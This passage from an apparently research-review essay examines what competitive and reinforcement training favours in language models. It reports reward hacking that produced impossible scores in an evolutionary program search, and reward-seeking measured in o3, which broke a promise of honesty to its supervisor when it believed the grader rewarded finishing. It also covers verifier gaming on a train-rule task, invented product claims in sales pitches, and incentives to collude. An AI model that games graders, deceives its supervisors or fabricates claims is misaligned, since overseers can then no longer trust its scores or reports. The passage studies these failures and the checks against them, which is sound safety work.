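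Fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the changes. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, although choosing the better of two posts can at most double a trait's share. The excess could be due to chance, since there were only about 17 such posts before training. A short round of fine-tuning could also have made the model less careful, regardless of which posts won. Training another copy on randomly chosen posts could test this.

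Human readers also preferred the trained model's pitches in the one case that El and Zou tested. When people compared pitches that Llama wrote before and after training, they chose the trained version 520 times out of 925 (56.2%). These choices came from only 38 people and covered 49 pairs of pitches, but were treated as independent, so the result is less certain than El and Zou calculated. It is still close to the 55.9% that the same model scored with simulated customers.

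The experiment shows what happens when an audience chooses between a model's messages, but it doesn't show an arms race because both messages in each pair came from the same model and the audience never changed.

### Whether skills learned in games carry over

Liu and colleagues asked whether competing at simple games could improve a model's reasoning on other tasks. They tested five models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, before and after 400 steps of self-play. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

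| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play had the best average for all five models. The gains were large for the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and small for the other two. Some of the base models' improvement may therefore come from learning to reason step by step and give a clear answer, which most developers already teach in other ways.

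In the games too, self-play left the model only slightly ahead of an instruction-tuned model that had not trained on them. Liu and colleagues had their 4-billion-parameter model play against Gemini 2.0 Flash in the three training games and three new ones. Self-play raised its average win rate from 18.7% to 59.5%, while the instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6%. In a new dice game, self-play raised the win rate from 0.2% to 99.8%, but the instruction-tuned model won 97.6% of its games.

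The models' reasoning gives some evidence of how a skill might transfer from games to maths. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for three habits in that reasoning. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, probably because fewer maths problems call for it.

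### How one false score takes over a population

A game in SPIRAL is worth at most one point, so a false win counts no more than a legitimate one. A score with no upper limit is more dangerous. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had language models evolve programs that fit 26 circles into a square, scored by the sum of the circles' radii. The best legitimate programs reached about 2.636. When the researchers left out their check for cheating, the highest recorded score was more than 10 billion. The experiment changed only the population of programs, not the models' weights.

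Such a score can spread quickly under the search's settings. The search kept five groups of up to five programs each, called islands. For 70% of new programs, it chose the parent from the top 20% of an island. In an island of five, the top 20% is a single program, so one program with a false score becomes the parent 70% of the time. No program with a valid score can replace it, because none can score anywhere near 10 billion. After every 50 new programs, the search also copied the best ones to neighbouring islands. A program with a false score could therefore reach all five islands within 200 new programs, and the unchecked runs with this model produced at least 450 on average.

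Counting wins instead of open-ended scores slows this down but doesn't stop it. Suppose 1% of the bots in an evolutionary tournament have an exploit that beats every bot without it, and all other matches are even. The exploit's share almost doubles each round at first, reaching 47% after six rounds and 99% after nine.

Ishibashi and colleagues added a reviewer between scoring and selection, a second agent that reads each new program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. If the reviewer finds an exploit, the program can't become a parent. It rejected 7.8% of the programs written by the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, in one set of runs and 16.6% in another. It rejected none written by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The reviewer was the weaker model, so it might have missed some exploits. However, the weaker model's programs also produced no impossible scores in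 the runs without a reviewer.

After the researchers discarded every score above 3, the best program from the unreviewed runs scored 2.63599, the same as the best from the reviewed runs. This result is less dramatic than their warning that a single false score can make the rest of a search meaningless. They ran each version only twice, and the good programs may have appeared before the false scores did. The search also took 30% of its parents from lower-scoring programs, which would have kept some lines of programs with valid scores going. In this task, a simple upper limit on scores would have excluded the worst false scores. A reviewer is more useful when a false score looks plausible, as a false win in a tournament usually does.

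### What training favours besides winning

Besides the traits visible in a model's output described so far, training may also change what the model is trying to achieve. Researchers have looked for one such change, called reward-seeking, but not in models competing with one another. A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its output, and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards.

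A reward-seeker is hard to recognise because it behaves like a helpful model whenever the grader and the user want the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. The preferences need to be opposed because a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too.

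The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
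| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test of honesty alone could have made it look better. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training. In a separate experiment, other researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, which raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

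The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait spread during training. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

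Varied training could favor reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, over habits that help in only one task. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 tasks. Ten updates reinforce a habit that helps in only one task, while all 1,000 can reinforce reward-seeking, assuming that what a model learns about graders in one task carries over to the others. With a single task, all 1,000 would reinforce both, and whichever was more common at the start would have the advantage. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

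Several things would have to be true for these results to apply to models trained against one another:

- The model must sometimes think about its grader already, since training can't spread a trait that never appears.
- Pleasing the grader must differ from playing well. In tic-tac-toe the rules decide who won, so the two are the same. They can differ if the grader is a simulated customer or another language model.
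- The games or opponents must be varied enough that narrow tricks earn little.

Trainers try to meet the last condition with good reason, because varied opponents should favour general skill, as they may have done in Core War. Variety should also discourage exploits of particular opponents, but not exploits of the game engine, which can work against anyone.

### Whether an opponent is harder to fool than a test

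Competition may nevertheless produce fewer exploits than a fixed test. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a model can exploit a fixed test. The model sees a set of trains and has to find the rule that determines which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". A loose checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for those trains, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one. The researchers trained two identical models, changing only the checker. The model trained with the loose checker increasingly gave answers that passed without containing a general rule.

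An opponent can learn to exploit this kind of weak play. If a poker bot learns a crude bluff that works only because its opponent always folds, the opponent will soon learn through self-play to call. The bluff then loses money, and training makes the bot less likely to use it. A trick that fools a fixed checker keeps working because the checker doesn't learn.

Liu and colleagues saw a difference of this kind when they trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving earlier than with self-play. They conclude that the model had learned to exploit a static opponent. The win rate alone can't establish that, since a model that had become better at the games would also win more often. The reasoning scores are better evidence, though they measure a different skill.

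Zero-sum scoring also removes one reason to collude. In SPIRAL, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so two copies of a model can't raise their combined reward by helping each other. Players in the prisoner's dilemma can raise their combined score by cooperating. Southampton's helper bots gave up their own points because the team wanted only one bot to win. A trainer who rewards a whole team for its best member's score would create the same incentive.

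These advantages depend on the opponent finding the weakness. KataGo trained against itself for years and still misjudged rings, because neither side had a reason to build them. A better fixed test can also reduce cheating. When Helff and colleagues replaced the loose checker with one that renamed the trains before testing the answer, lists of names failed and general rules still passed. The model trained with this checker showed almost no cheating.

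El and Zou's models competed against a rival that had no way to challenge a false claim. The customers saw two pitches and chose one without looking at the product description. If the rival could have pointed out that the description never mentioned silicone, the model that invented this detail might have lost the sale.
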